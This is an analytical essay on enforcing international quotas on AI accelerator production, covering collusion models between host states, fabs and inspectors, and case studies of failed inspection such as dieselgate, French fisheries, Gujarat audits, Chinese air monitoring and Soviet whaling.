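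The subsidy model also bears on S, because overproduction lowers the price, which benefits buyers. A country that imports accelerators and makes none has a commercial reason to welcome another country's breach, and may be slow to join sanctions unless it cares about the cap itself.

Brander and Spencer acknowledge that their result can change if firms compete in a different way, and that having more firms in the home country weakens the case for a subsidy. The case also disappears when the home firm is the world's only supplier, because it has no rival to take profit from, and expanding output beyond the most profitable level only lowers the price of what it already sells. TSMC, with about 90 percent of the most advanced fabrication, is close to that position.

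### Why small producers gain more from each extra chip

The effect of market share can be worked out exactly. Suppose a country's firms sell q chips out of a world total of Q, at a price p that falls as Q rises. One more chip brings in p, but it also slightly lowers the price of the q chips the country was already selling. If the other producers keep their output fixed, the country's extra revenue, called its marginal revenue, is

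marginal revenue = p × (1 − share/elasticity),

where the share is q/Q and the elasticity is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. With an elasticity of 1.5, a host with 90 percent of the market keeps 0.4p on an extra chip, and a host with 10 percent keeps 0.93p.

Suppose the world makes 10 million accelerators a year and sells them at $40,000 each. One country adds 100,000, or 1 percent, and the price falls by about two-thirds of 1 percent, or $267. The extra chips bring in about $4 billion. If the country was already selling 9 million, it loses $2.4 billion on those and is left with about $1.6 billion. A country that was selling 1 million loses only $267 million and keeps about $3.7 billion.

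Small producers therefore have the stronger commercial motive to exceed a quota. A large producer has reason to want strict inspection of everyone else, since in the example the small country's breach costs the large one $2.4 billion through lower prices. Oil producers differ greatly in market share, so their record under production quotas offers a test of this.

These results depend heavily on the elasticity, and 1.5 is only an assumption. If the elasticity were 1, the host with 90 percent of the market would keep $4,000 on an extra accelerator, less than the $6,400 it costs to make a B200, so it would lose money by overproducing. If the elasticity were 5, that host would keep 0.82p and the other would keep 0.98p, so market share would hardly matter.

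For Taiwan, p is the price that TSMC charges, which is only a small part of what an accelerator sells for. When overproduction lowers the accelerator's price, it hurts mainly the United States, through Nvidia. Both countries are large sellers at their own stage of production. China is a small seller, so an extra chip from SMIC would have little effect on the price of SMIC's other chips. But China would probably overproduce mainly to supply its own AI developers, a motive that market share doesn't capture.

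### Supervisors who can collude

An international agreement would rely on the host state to check the fab on behalf of the other parties. Economists study this kind of arrangement as a three-level hierarchy: a principal who wants something done, an agent who does it, and a supervisor who watches the agent and reports to the principal. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), an early version of a model he published in 1986, Tirole examines what happens when the supervisor and the agent can make a private deal.

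In Tirole's model, the principal cannot see how hard the agent works, but the supervisor gets some evidence of it. If the principal can observe every payment between the supervisor and the agent, it can pay the supervisor a fixed wage, which leaves the supervisor no reason to lie, and base the agent's pay on the supervisor's report. This arrangement can fail when payments between them are hidden. In Tirole's example, an owner sees only how many pieces arrive from a worker, and an engineer samples them for faults. If a bad report reduces what the owner pays, the engineer and the worker can hide the faults and share the savings. The engineer's reports are then worthless, and the owner would do better not to hire an engineer.

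This is an extreme case. Tirole points out that a supervisor can still be useful if the principal observes some result that depends on the agent's work. For a fab, memory makers' sales records could provide such a result. A host state that reported 100,000 accelerators would have to explain why the fab's customers bought enough memory for 115,000.

Tirole's examples of such hierarchies include one made up of voters, their government and a firm that it regulates. He expects hidden payments to be mostly non-monetary, such as jobs for officials after they leave office, votes, or the absence of strikes. A host state's position is worse in one respect, because corporate tax on extra chips is a lawful payment from the fab to its supervisor. The payment requires no private deal, so banning bribes would not stop it.

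*A Three-Tier Agency Model with Collusive Auditing* (Suzuki, 2011) gives a simple way to estimate the price of honest reporting. If the agent loses U when the supervisor reports the truth, the agent will pay up to U for silence. Some of the payment's value is lost on the way, so the supervisor gets only kU, where k is at most 1. To keep the supervisor honest, the principal must offer a reward of at least kU. In the chip example, U is the $500 million profit and k is the state's share through tax and dividends, 24.8 percent. The parties would therefore have to pay the host about $124 million for reporting the breach, which is the same amount as G.

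Governments would find such a reward hard to defend, and it could tempt a host to let breaches happen in order to report them. The reward can also be wasteful. *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1996) considers a principal who cannot tell honest auditors from dishonest ones, and so has to reward both for refusing a bribe, although the honest ones would have refused it anyway. The principal may sometimes do better to tolerate some collusion, even though this weakens deterrence.

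Another remedy is to bring in outside inspectors. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree 1993) models a company whose shareholders can use two kinds of auditor to check a manager who knows more than they do. Internal auditors are free but may collude with the manager, while external auditors are expensive but are assumed never to collude. The shareholders may do best to send external auditors at random, which gives them much of the deterrent effect without paying for an outside audit every time. In the chip case, suppose international inspectors visit one quarter in eight and, when there is a breach, find it on 80 percent of their visits. D is then 10 percent, before counting anything that intelligence agencies or the fab's customers might reveal.

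Their paper also warns that raising the manager's punishment raises the bribe the manager will offer, which makes collusion more expensive to prevent. A fab facing a $5 billion fine would offer a lot to avoid an honest report, perhaps a new plant in the minister's region. Heavier penalties on the state don't have this drawback, because they raise the bribe the state would require to stay silent.

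It is convenient to assume that an international inspectorate never colludes. Kofman and Lawarree's later paper, *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (1996), drops this assumption and supposes that every available supervisor can be bought. The principal sends two supervisors at once and compares their reports. When the reports differ, the one who told the truth can prove it and receives a reward R, while the liar receives a punishment P. An agent protecting a rent of π can offer each supervisor at most π/2. If P and R both exceed π/2, each supervisor does better by telling the truth, whatever the other does.

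With $500 million at stake, the agent could offer each supervisor up to $250 million, so the reward and the punishment would both have to exceed that. The Taiwanese authorities could count packaged accelerators and the South Korean authorities could count memory stacks, with a reward for whichever exposed the other. But Kofman and Lawarree's result requires that the two supervisors cannot communicate, and they note that collusion becomes more likely if the game is repeated. Taiwan and South Korea could easily talk, and the game would repeat every quarter.

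Sending a second supervisor only some of the time saves money, but the result then holds only if the principal sometimes but not always tells the second supervisor that it is the second. A supervisor who knows that a colleague has already taken a bribe can demand more than the agent can afford, and the agent never knows whether it is dealing with such a supervisor.

All this assumes that the audits take place. Khalil and Lawarree (2006) study a principal who can't commit to auditing in advance. An auditor whose independence is easy to compromise may then be useless, and even very stiff penalties for fraud do not make it worth hiring. They derive a demand for independent external auditors from this result. Parties to a chip agreement could face the same commitment problem, because inspections look like an unnecessary expense after a few years without a reported breach. Fixing the number of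 inspections in the treaty would help.

### Repeated dealings

A host state would repeatedly decide whether to enforce. Suppose it tolerates 100,000 extra accelerators every quarter until outsiders find out. With a 10 percent chance of detection each quarter, the overproduction lasts ten quarters and earns the state $1.24 billion on average. That total is the same threshold for S as before, and discounting future money doesn't change it, because discounting reduces the gains and the expected penalties by the same proportion. But false records accumulate, and a single leak could expose two years of them, so D and S would probably both rise over time. An individual minister may be less patient than the state, since one who leaves office after a year has only about a 34 percent chance of being there when the breach is discovered.

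Repeated dealings also make it easier for the fab and its inspectors to collude. Acemoglu shows in *A Dynamic Model of Collusion* that a monitor and an agent can collude without a side contract if the monitor expects to benefit from a continuing relationship and the agent can credibly threaten those benefits. A chipmaker that decides where to build its next fab has this kind of leverage over its government, even if it never asks for anything.

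Between states, repetition can have the opposite effect, because a violation puts future cooperation at risk. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on chips that would themselves enforce agreed rules, models two powers and assumes that if either detects a violation by the other, it also abandons the agreement and an unrestricted race follows. S then includes the agreement's entire future value. A state that valued the agreement at $25 million a quarter and discounted the future at 2 percent a quarter would lose $1.25 billion if it collapsed. With D at 10 percent, that loss is just enough to deter the breach in the example.

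The other side may not give up the agreement over 100,000 excess chips, because withdrawing would hurt it too. A host state may reasonably bet that the other side would protest but stay in. A threat to withdraw is more believable against a breach large enough to change the balance of power, so a host state could still get away with many small ones.

### Divided governments

These models treat the supervisor as having a single set of interests. In a real government, the finance ministry receives the tax, the foreign ministry deals with the sanctions, and the inspectors who sign the false report may gain nothing. An economics minister who cares about the full $124 million but feels only a fifth of any sanctions would enforce the quota only if they expected S to be at least $6.2 billion. The state might then tolerate a breach that is against its own interest.

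Division also makes secrets harder to keep. If five officials know the true figure, and each has a 3 percent chance of disclosing it in a given quarter, the chance that at least one does is about 14 percent. That alone would lower the S needed for deterrence to about $880 million. Opposition parties, courts and a free press should raise these chances, so G > D × S probably describes a closed government better than an open one. However, the calculation assumes that the officials act independently, and an official who sees colleagues keeping quiet may do the same.

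### States that value the cap

A government may also want the quota to work because it fears what uncontrolled AI development would do. Let H be the harm it expects from the extra chips even if nobody finds out, and C the loss it expects if the other parties do find out and abandon their own limits. It then tolerates the breach only when

G > H + D × (S + C).

H is probably small for a minor producer and larger for a major one. If a country with 90 percent of world output exceeds its quota by 15 percent, world output rises by 13.5 percent, compared with 1.5 percent for the same overrun by a country with a 10 percent share. A dominant producer therefore has less reason to break a cap it supports, and it also gains less commercially from each extra chip.

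For a government that takes the danger seriously, C could be far larger than any sanction. A loss of $12.4 billion would deter it even at a 1 percent chance of detection. But C depends on what other governments are doing. If the government already suspects its rivals of cheating, it has little protection left to lose, and its best course may be to cheat as well. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) finds something similar in a model of two rival countries that can agree to pause AI development. Cooperation can hold in the model, but racing by both countries is also stable.

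In Gan's model, a joint pause requires monitoring even though both countries gain from it, because each is still tempted to advance in secret. The pause can hold only if the monitoring needed to deter this costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. In his example, it can hold for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out cooperation from the start.

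The pause has a time limit because computing capacity keeps growing during it, doubling every six months in the example. As capacity grows, a secret project can catch up faster, which leaves the other country less time to respond. The figures are assumed, and the countries in Gan's scenario are pausing AI development, not capping chip output. A quota that worked would slow the growth in computing capacity and presumably let such a pause last longer, while each breach that a host state tolerated would reduce that extra time.

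## How regulators come to protect the firms they inspect

Regulatory capture can leave overproduction unreported even when the host state would be better off stopping it. Inspectors and their managers may protect the chipmaker to preserve their budgets, their careers and their long working relationships with the firm. In formal models of collusion, the firm pays for a false report, but capture often involves no payment, which makes it much harder to prove.

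### How an inspectorate drifts towards the firm

Inspectors depend on the firm for information. If they doubt a fab's claim that 15,000 missing accelerators failed final testing, they need the test logs and someone who can interpret them, and most people with that skill learned it at a chipmaker. They will also need the fab's engineers to cooperate next quarter. Accepting the explanation is easier, and after a few years the agency may have adopted the firm's definition of a failed chip.

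Inspectors' hope of a later job at the fab adds to this, especially where one chipmaker dominates, as TSMC does in Taiwan, and chip engineers have few comparable employers. Hiring inspectors from the industry has mixed effects. A former process engineer may give old colleagues the benefit of the doubt, but also knows where a fab could hide an extra batch. An agency that banned moves in both directions would struggle to find competent staff.

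Fear of losing jobs in the region affects inspections through the agency's budget. Some of the legislators who vote on the budget represent the towns around the fab. If inspectors stop a production line, those legislators hear from the workers long before they hear from a foreign government, so the head of the agency learns which findings could threaten its funding.

In many industries the firm also hires and pays its own inspector, so strict inspectors lose clients to lenient ones. This influence has the best evidence, because researchers have tested it in a randomised trial. Career moves and job fears would plausibly affect a chip inspectorate, but nobody has measured their effects because no such inspectorate exists.

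The economist George Stigler gave the best-known explanation of why industries tend to win these contests in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971). In ProMarket's (2021) summary, a small group of producers can organise to lobby, fund campaigns and offer politicians jobs after they leave office, while consumers are numerous, each has little at stake, and most are badly informed. Stigler concluded that an industry as a rule acquires its regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". An output quota is an extreme case of this imbalance, because a handful of chipmakers bear the cost while any benefit goes to everyone in the world.

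Stigler was mainly explaining who gets favourable rules from the state, not why an inspector overlooks a breach. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture". His argument implies that an established chipmaker may want a quota, because quotas raise prices, provided that it binds other firms more tightly. A captured inspectorate might therefore look strict, pursuing every small newcomer while leaving the largest firm's yield figures unchallenged.

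### What would count as proof

Stigler's claim is sweeping, and a later ProMarket essay lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. Several generations of researchers have shown that agency decisions correlate with what industry wants, but Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* that this doesn't establish capture, because an agency may agree with a firm on the merits. They ask for evidence showing what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about.

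A quota makes part of this test easier than usual. The parties set the limit in the treaty, so nobody has to argue about what the public interest is, and a certificate that understates output clearly departs from what they agreed. Intent is difficult to prove, because if the inspectors simply believed the engineers, there may be no email, payment or meeting to find.

Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, add that capture varies in degree and kind between agencies, so a national inspectorate will not necessarily end up working for its chipmaker. A treaty should not require proof of capture before anyone can act, because even scholars with years to study an agency often can't prove it.

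### Germany's vehicle authority and the diesel scandal

A carmaker can't sell a new model in the European Union until a national authority approves it, and one authority's approval is valid throughout the EU. Germany's authority is the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt (KBA). The approval process includes a laboratory test of exhaust gases, including nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs. EU law bans "defeat devices", which weaken a car's exhaust cleaning outside the test.

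In September 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had installed illegal software of this kind. It was in 11 million vehicles, 8.5 million of them in Europe, according to *Type Approval Authorities' EMIS hearings* (2016), a briefing from the European campaign group Transport & Environment. KBA had approved many of these cars without noticing anything wrong. KBA and its Italian, Dutch and Luxembourg counterparts gave evidence to a European Parliament inquiry, and Transport & Environment concluded from their answers that none of them had checked cars beyond the standard test.

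The inquiry also found that no national authority in the EU had suspected or searched for defeat devices, L24 reported, although governments and the European Commission had known for more than a decade that diesels emitted far more on the road than in the laboratory. When some countries ran new tests after the scandal, almost all recent diesel models were well over the nitrogen oxide limits, some by more than ten times, according to the EU's auditors as quoted in Powertrain International's *Dieselgate. The European Court of Auditors gave its opinion*.

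The approval system gave authorities several reasons not to look for violations. Transport & Environment (2017) described it as a market in which the carmaker chose its authority and paid for the service. A strict authority therefore risked losing business. Some authorities sold approvals commercially, and others specialised in their own country's carmakers. The tests usually took place in the carmaker's laboratory while a paid technical service watched. Only the authority that had granted an approval could enforce it, so neither the Commission nor another country could order a recall if that authority was lenient.

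It is less clear whether this was capture. The parliamentary inquiry's co-rapporteur, Gerben-Jan Gerbrandy, blamed "undue delays in decision-making, negligence and maladministration", according to EUbusiness, which could equally describe a weak agency. Volkswagen's software counts slightly against the idea that the firm controlled KBA, because a carmaker that controls its regulator has less need to deceive it. But Volkswagen also used the software in the United States, so it may have been trying to deceive other regulators. By the standard of Carpenter and Moss, it is well established that KBA departed from the public interest, but not that the industry had a part in its failure to look.

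KBA did act once outsiders had exposed the fraud. In October 2015 it ordered Volkswagen to recall about 2.4 million cars in Germany, and it then approved software updates to fix them. But in 2023 an environmental group won a case against KBA in an administrative court in Schleswig. The court ruled that KBA's approval of one update was unlawful because the new software still reduced exhaust cleaning at ordinary outdoor temperatures.

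The EU responded with Regulation 2018/858, which has applied since September 2020. The European Court of Auditors says the Commission can now review the work of national authorities, test vehicles itself, suspend or withdraw approvals, and impose penalties of up to €30,000 per vehicle. Member states must also test cars already on the market, at least one for every 40,000 newly registered the year before. According to *EU vehicle emissions laws improved since Dieselgate, but challenges remain*, the auditors expected improvement but warned that market checks would still depend on how member states carried them out.

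Similar powers over fabs could help an international inspectorate. A fine of €30,000 for each extra accelerator would be at least six times the $5,000 profit in the earlier example. Product testing would work less well for chips, though. The Commission can buy a car from a dealer and find the defeat device in it, but an accelerator made above the quota is identical to one made within it, so inspectors couldn't tell from buying one how many the fab had produced. Outsiders would need access to the fab's production records, which the host state controls.

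### France pays for its inspectors

The EU can also fine a member state for inspecting badly, as it did to France over undersized fish. EU rules set minimum sizes, mainly to protect young hake, and each country polices its own ports. In 1991 the EU's Court of Justice found that France had failed to do this properly between 1984 and 1987. France promised to do its utmost, and the Commission used its right to send its own inspectors to check.

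*Judgment of the Court of Justice, Commission v France, Case C-304/02* (2005) reports that Commission inspectors found undersized fish on each of six visits between 1996 and 1999. On five visits, no official with the power to record an offence was checking the landings or sales. On the other, such officials watched the sale and did nothing. Auction houses had a code for undersized fish, "00", which appeared in public sales documents in breach of EU marketing rules. The inspectors found it still in use in June 2001.

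In its defence, France pointed to new patrol boats, a fisheries task force and a national control plan, but its own figures undermined its case. It reported 73 offences against the size rules for 2001, of which eight led to a fine. In 2002 it passed an amnesty that covered many fisheries offences with fines of up to €750. Inspections fell in 2003, which France attributed partly to an oil spill that had occupied its patrol vessels and partly to better compliance by fishermen, but the Court did not accept any of these arguments as an excuse.

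The Court needed only an "objective finding" that France had not met its obligations, so the judges didn't ask why the officials had failed to act. The reason could have been a lack of capacity, which absent inspectors suggest, or capture, which inspectors watching an illegal sale suggest. The Court inferred from the similarity of the reports over several years that France's controls were structurally inadequate. It also held that once the Commission had produced enough evidence, France had to rebut it in detail. A chip treaty could likewise avoid the need to prove intent by making the host state liable for a repeatedly false count, whether or not anyone can show who arranged it.

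The Court calculated the penalty by multiplying a basic daily amount by factors for seriousness (10 out of a possible 20), duration (3, the maximum) and ability to pay (21.1):

€500 × 10 × 3 × 21.1 = €316,500 a day.

France had to pay a lump sum of €20 million, plus €57,761,250 for every six months in which it still had not complied. No member state had received both kinds of penalty before, according to Agence Europe. France paid the lump sum, and in 2006 the Commission demanded a half-yearly payment as well, as *EU-Hof legt Frankrijk extra boete van 57 mln euro op* records. France challenged that demand in court and lost.

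France's penalty went to the EU's budget, so it was a real loss to France, unlike a fine that a host state collects from its own chipmaker. It was also probably large compared with anything the French treasury gained from small hake. Chips are worth far more, and a host state that gains $124 million a quarter from 100,000 extra accelerators would make $248 million in six months, more than four times the number of euros France had to pay. Doubling the seriousness factor to its maximum would raise the half-yearly penalty only to about €115.5 million.

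Delay was the other weakness. Eighteen years passed between the last of the original failings and the first fine. Wenneras (2006) explains that a periodic penalty runs only from the second judgment, so a state can ignore the first one for years and pay nothing. He thought adding a lump sum fixed this, because it also punishes the time already lost. Computing capacity grows so quickly that a chip agreement could fail long before such a long procedure ended.

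France also paid because it belonged to a union whose court it had agreed to obey. Even there, thirteen governments argued that the Court could not impose both penalties at once, and only four argued that it could. Governments negotiating a chip quota would presumably resist such penalties at least as hard, and those that signed could still refuse to pay.

### Auditors in Gujarat who reported what the client wanted

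Both European cases show lax inspection, but they can't isolate its cause. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised trial that comes much closer to doing so. The Indian state of Gujarat requires heavily polluting factories to send its pollution regulator a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The average reported price, 24,000 rupees (about $480), was well below the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors had probably not taken them.

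The trial covered 473 factories over two years, 2009 and 2010. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers and the regulator changed four things together:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
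- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

The other factories kept the old system, and near the end the researchers secretly repeated some of those audits too. Auditors had reported 7 percent of these factories as over the limit for smoke particles, while the repeat measurements put 59 percent over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with only 19 percent of the repeat readings. Auditors who invented numbers apparently chose ones that were legal but not suspiciously low. The parties to a chip quota could look for a similar pattern, although a fab that honestly aims to use its whole quota would also report totals just below it.

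Across all pollutants, 29 percent of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The reforms cut this by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked for factories under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new rules. This is strong evidence that the incentives caused the false reports and that replacing the auditors would not have addressed the cause.

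Average pollution from the factories also fell by a modest 0.21 standard deviations, though the estimate drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 if a few extreme readings are given less weight. The dirtiest factories cut their pollution the most, and the share of factories within the legal limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues link this pattern to the regulator's habit of saving its harshest penalties for the worst offenders. In the year before the trial, the regulator cut off water or electricity to about one factory in ten.

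The trial can't show which of the four changes produced the results, because the factories received all four together. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that it had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomise its timing.

The Gujarat trial is good evidence against letting a chipmaker choose and pay whoever certifies its output. It offers less help when the host state is reluctant to enforce the quota. Gujarat's regulator wanted accurate reports, helped design the reform and could shut down a factory that broke the rules. A government that would rather not know about the extra chips will ignore better audits, so applying the reforms to fabs also depends on who receives the results.

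### Chinese air readings before and after automation

China's air-pollution figures offer a closer parallel to a government that falsifies its own reports. City officials' promotions depended partly on meeting environmental targets, and until 2012 or later their own bureaus collected the readings and sent them to the central government, which did not validate them. The central government then connected the monitoring stations to a national network that transmitted readings in real time. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared what 654 stations reported just before and just after the switch.

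Automation doesn't change the air itself, so a sudden jump in reported pollution when a city automates suggests that it had been underreporting. The study looked at PM10, particles no wider than 10 micrometres, in 123 cities that automated on different dates. The instruments and the method for measuring PM10 stayed the same, but reported concentrations jumped by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35 percent of the average after automation. Satellite measurements of haze showed no jump. Before automation, the cities seem to have left out roughly a third of the pollution, compared with the 13 percent of output that the fab in the earlier example leaves out.

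The jump was even larger, at 57 micrograms, in cities that waited for the official deadline, which suggests that it didn't come from cities picking a convenient date for the switch. Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, reproduced the results and found that they held under different treatments of the weather data.

Greenstone and colleagues could test 74 cities individually and found statistically clear under-reporting in 33. Poorer and more polluted cities under-reported more, while a measure of how many local officials had corruption convictions explained little. One would expect more under-reporting from a host state whose economy depends heavily on its chipmaker, because it too would have more to hide.

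Officials also concentrated on PM10, which determined a city's official pollution score more than 90 percent of the time. Readings for nitrogen dioxide, measured at the same stations, rose by only 6 percent after automation, and those for sulphur dioxide showed no clear change. A host state that falsifies its accelerator count may likewise leave related records alone if they don't count towards the quota, which would be another reason to check memory purchases and packaging wafers.

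The automatic network worked partly because a higher government could enforce it. Beijing could order every city to connect, set the deadline and decide who got promoted. When officials in Xi'an blocked monitoring equipment with cotton, the odd readings alerted the national authorities and police made arrests, according to AFP's *Chinese officials 'interfered' with air pollution data* (2016). Two months later China made such tampering a crime, as Caixin's *Nation Criminalizes Tampering with Air Pollution Data* (2016) reported. A sovereign host state has no government above it, so it can refuse to install a meter in its fab, and no outside authority can arrest its inspectors for blocking one.

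Even with these powers, the central government did not end the manipulation. Some cities, no longer able to edit the readings easily, cleaned the air around the monitors instead. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring*, found that pollution near automated monitors fell by 3.2 percent compared with areas farther away. The chip equivalent would be to run the metered packaging line within the quota and package the other chips somewhere without a meter.

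In 2016 the central government took control of the stations from the cities. It chose six private firms to operate them, paid those firms itself and assigned each one cities scattered across the country, so that none would grow too close to local officials. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) found that the cities responded by giving their assigned monitor other business. The probability that a city had awarded a contract to the firm running its stations rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5 percent. After these contracts, the stations reported less pollution, but satellite measurements showed no change. The extra contracts came from cities whose leaders were still young enough to be promoted.

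Fisman and colleagues estimate that in cities with such contracts, collusion cancelled between 65 and 130 percent of the improvement that outsourcing had brought. Cities also took fewer enforcement actions over air pollution against firms within 15 kilometres of a monitor. The estimate is rough, and contracts and lower readings could have a common cause, though the satellite comparison makes an innocent explanation less plausible. An international inspectorate that hired a measurement company to count chips would face the same danger if that company also sold equipment to the host state's fabs. Even if an international fund paid the company, the inspectorate would still have to bar it from other work for the host state and its chipmakers, and few companies that understand chip production could afford to lose those customers.

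## National inspectors who helped break whaling quotas

Between 1948 and the 1970s, the Soviet Union killed almost 180,000 more whales than it reported, with its own inspectors aboard the ships. The inspectors left secret reports that quote telegrams from their ministry, so their reasons for failing to act are much less in doubt than those of officials at Germany's vehicle authority and in the French ports, which are still partly guesswork.

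### International limits and state production targets

In December 1946, fifteen countries signed a whaling convention, which the International Whaling Commission (IWC) administers. The IWC limited the total Antarctic catch, set minimum lengths, closed some areas and seasons, and banned the killing of the most depleted species. *Too Much Is Never Enough*, by Ivashchenko and Clapham, reports that the five main whaling countries then divided the Antarctic total among themselves, with 20 percent going to the USSR. Each country reported its own catch to a central statistics bureau. Each whaling fleet had catcher boats and a factory ship that processed the whales, and the factory ship had to carry an inspector from its own country.

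Soviet planners gave each fleet a production target that took no account of the IWC's limits. *Soviet Illegal Whaling* (Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, 2011) reports that crews earned a 25 percent bonus for meeting the target and 60 percent for beating it by a fifth, and that planners often set the next year's target at whatever the crew had just achieved. Planners measured output by the weight of the whales caught, so a rotten carcass that the crew threw overboard still counted. The Sovetskaya Rossiya fleet had a target of 128,500 tons in 1961–62 and caught almost 142,000. It also beat its next target of 138,150 tons.

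Whale populations could not support such growth, and fleets met their targets by killing whatever they found. In 1966, inspectors with the Dalniy Vostok fleet recorded that it had broken the rules in killing 4,391 of its 6,006 whales, and the fleet still missed its target.

The ministry that ran the whaling industry also appointed the inspectors and paid their salaries. The inspectors received every type of production bonus, including some that the fleet's scientists did not get. An inspector who enforced the rules would have cut his own pay and the pay of the crew he had to live with for seven or eight months.

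In their 1967 report, the Dalniy Vostok inspectors described their main task as "assisting with fulfilment of the State plan targets" and reducing violations. That September, after missing its August target, the fleet found a group of protected right whales off Sakhalin and killed 126 of them. It finished the month 69 percent over its target for gross output. By the inspectors' count, 68.3 percent of the season's whales were caught illegally. They issued warnings or fines for 618 whales, and the fines totalled 780 roubles, a little over one rouble per whale. Only one of the 132 right whales killed that year led to a penalty.

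Some inspectors did try to stop illegal hunting. In 1968, an inspector with the Vladivostok fleet cabled Moscow to report that the captain was killing protected bowhead whales. The hunt went on for another two weeks before the ministry ordered the captain to stop. That season's report listed 869 violations, for which 21 people paid fines totalling 1,540 roubles, about 73 roubles each. In one fleet, where the average salary was 3,600 roubles a year before bonuses, meeting the target all year earned about 900 roubles more, twelve times the average fine.

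Also in 1968, the Dalniy Vostok inspectors banned hunting undersized sperm whales and asked Moscow what to do, since the fleet was finding hardly any others. A vice-minister of fisheries replied that they should work with the captains to ensure "the unconditional fulfillment of the plan target". The fleet then began killing undersized whales on a large scale. At one point two telegrams arrived together. In one, a more senior vice-minister objected to the illegal catches. The other was a request for 12,000 tons more than the plan required. The inspectors gave the captains strict warnings, and for three days the fleet caught nothing. According to Ivashchenko and Clapham, production targets seem always to have taken priority in the end.

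This was complicity in the strict sense, because senior officials knew about the breach and told the inspectors to help with it. Some officials wanted the rules obeyed, but they did not control the targets or the bonuses.

### Two sets of records

For each whale, the catcher crew and the scientists filled in a form called a whale passport, which gave its species, sex, length and place of capture. These details were generally accurate. Every day or week, the inspector and an officer called the Engineer of Whaling "cleaned" the figures for use abroad. They deleted protected whales, nursing mothers and undersized animals, or replaced them with species the fleet could lawfully catch. They left in a few violations to make the data look realistic. The ministry in Moscow coordinated the fleets' figures before sending them to the statistics bureau, probably so that the combined total would fit the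 Soviet quota. It kept the true figures secret and used them for research and administration.

*Soviet catches of whales in the North Pacific*, by Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, compares three secret internal reports on the Dalniy Vostok fleet's 1967 season. The production report lists 4,785 whales, with no blue, right or gray whales among them. The scientists and the inspectors recorded 5,097, including 43 blue, 132 right and 124 gray whales. People who had worked in the fleets said the scientists' and inspectors' figures were correct, so the paper uses those where available.

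The corrected totals show which species the fleets hid and which they invented.

| Species and ocean | Reported | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| Humpback, Antarctic | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Southern right, Antarctic | 4 | 3,368 |
| Fin, Antarctic | 52,931 | 44,960 |
| Sperm, North Pacific | 132,505 | 153,686 |
| Right, North Pacific | 11 | 681 |
| Sei, North Pacific | 11,363 | 7,698 |
| All species, Antarctic, 1946–86 | 185,778 | 338,336 |
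| All species, North Pacific, 1948–79 | 169,638 | 190,183 |

Soviet fleets could lawfully catch fin and sei whales for most of this period, so reporting invented catches of these species could account for oil and meat from protected whales. The estimate of almost 180,000 unreported whales is about a third of the roughly 534,000 that the USSR killed. It includes about 5,600 sperm whales for North Pacific seasons with no true records.

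The difference between the USSR's reported and actual catch totals understates the deception, because the whales it invented cancel out some of those it hid. In the North Pacific the totals differ by about 20,500, but the USSR left out about 25,600 whales of the species it under-reported. It also gave a false length or sex for many of the whales it did report.

The false records also misled the IWC when it set later rules. Soviet fleets in the North Pacific were killing large numbers of undersized female sperm whales and reporting them as males. The IWC concluded that whalers were killing too many males, and in 1972 it lowered the minimum length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres so that they would take more females, which were already badly depleted.

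### Why nobody exposed it for 45 years

Other governments had good reason to suspect Soviet cheating. By the mid-1960s the IWC had cut the Antarctic limit to 4,500 "blue whale units", where one unit was one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales. The Soviet share was 900 units, far too little to occupy four large fleets. In 1966–67 the Sovetskaya Rossiya fleet alone caught 1,018 units, against a quota of 1,067 for all three Soviet fleets then in the Antarctic. Ivashchenko and Clapham think other countries may have assumed that Soviet whaling ran at a loss. Spare capacity would be an even weaker sign of cheating at a fab, because a tight quota would leave honest fabs partly idle too.

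There was also biological evidence. In the early 1960s the IWC asked three independent scientists to assess the Antarctic stocks. Other countries' fleets were catching fewer and smaller whales for the same effort, but the Soviet figures didn't show this trend, so the scientists left most of them out. Soviet fleets also returned two tags that researchers had fired into humpbacks, but said they had found one in a sperm whale and the other in a fin whale. Humpback numbers off eastern Australia and New Zealand then collapsed, and the shore whaling stations in both countries had to close. Two Soviet fleets had killed about 25,000 humpbacks in two seasons.

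Nobody formally accused the USSR at the IWC. At meetings in Norway in 1960, whaling companies and officials discussed the charge that the USSR voted for strict limits because only its competitors obeyed them. But they feared that the USSR would withdraw from the convention if they said so openly. The convention also had a procedure for countries to report their own violations, but none for reporting another country's.

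The fraud stayed secret even though each of the largest fleets employed more than a thousand people. If each person had independently had a one in a thousand chance of exposing it in a given season, it would have come out in most seasons. But they all lived under the same state, which classified the true data and told crews how to answer questions about their catches. The state could also take away the document that let sailors go to sea if they misbehaved in a foreign port.

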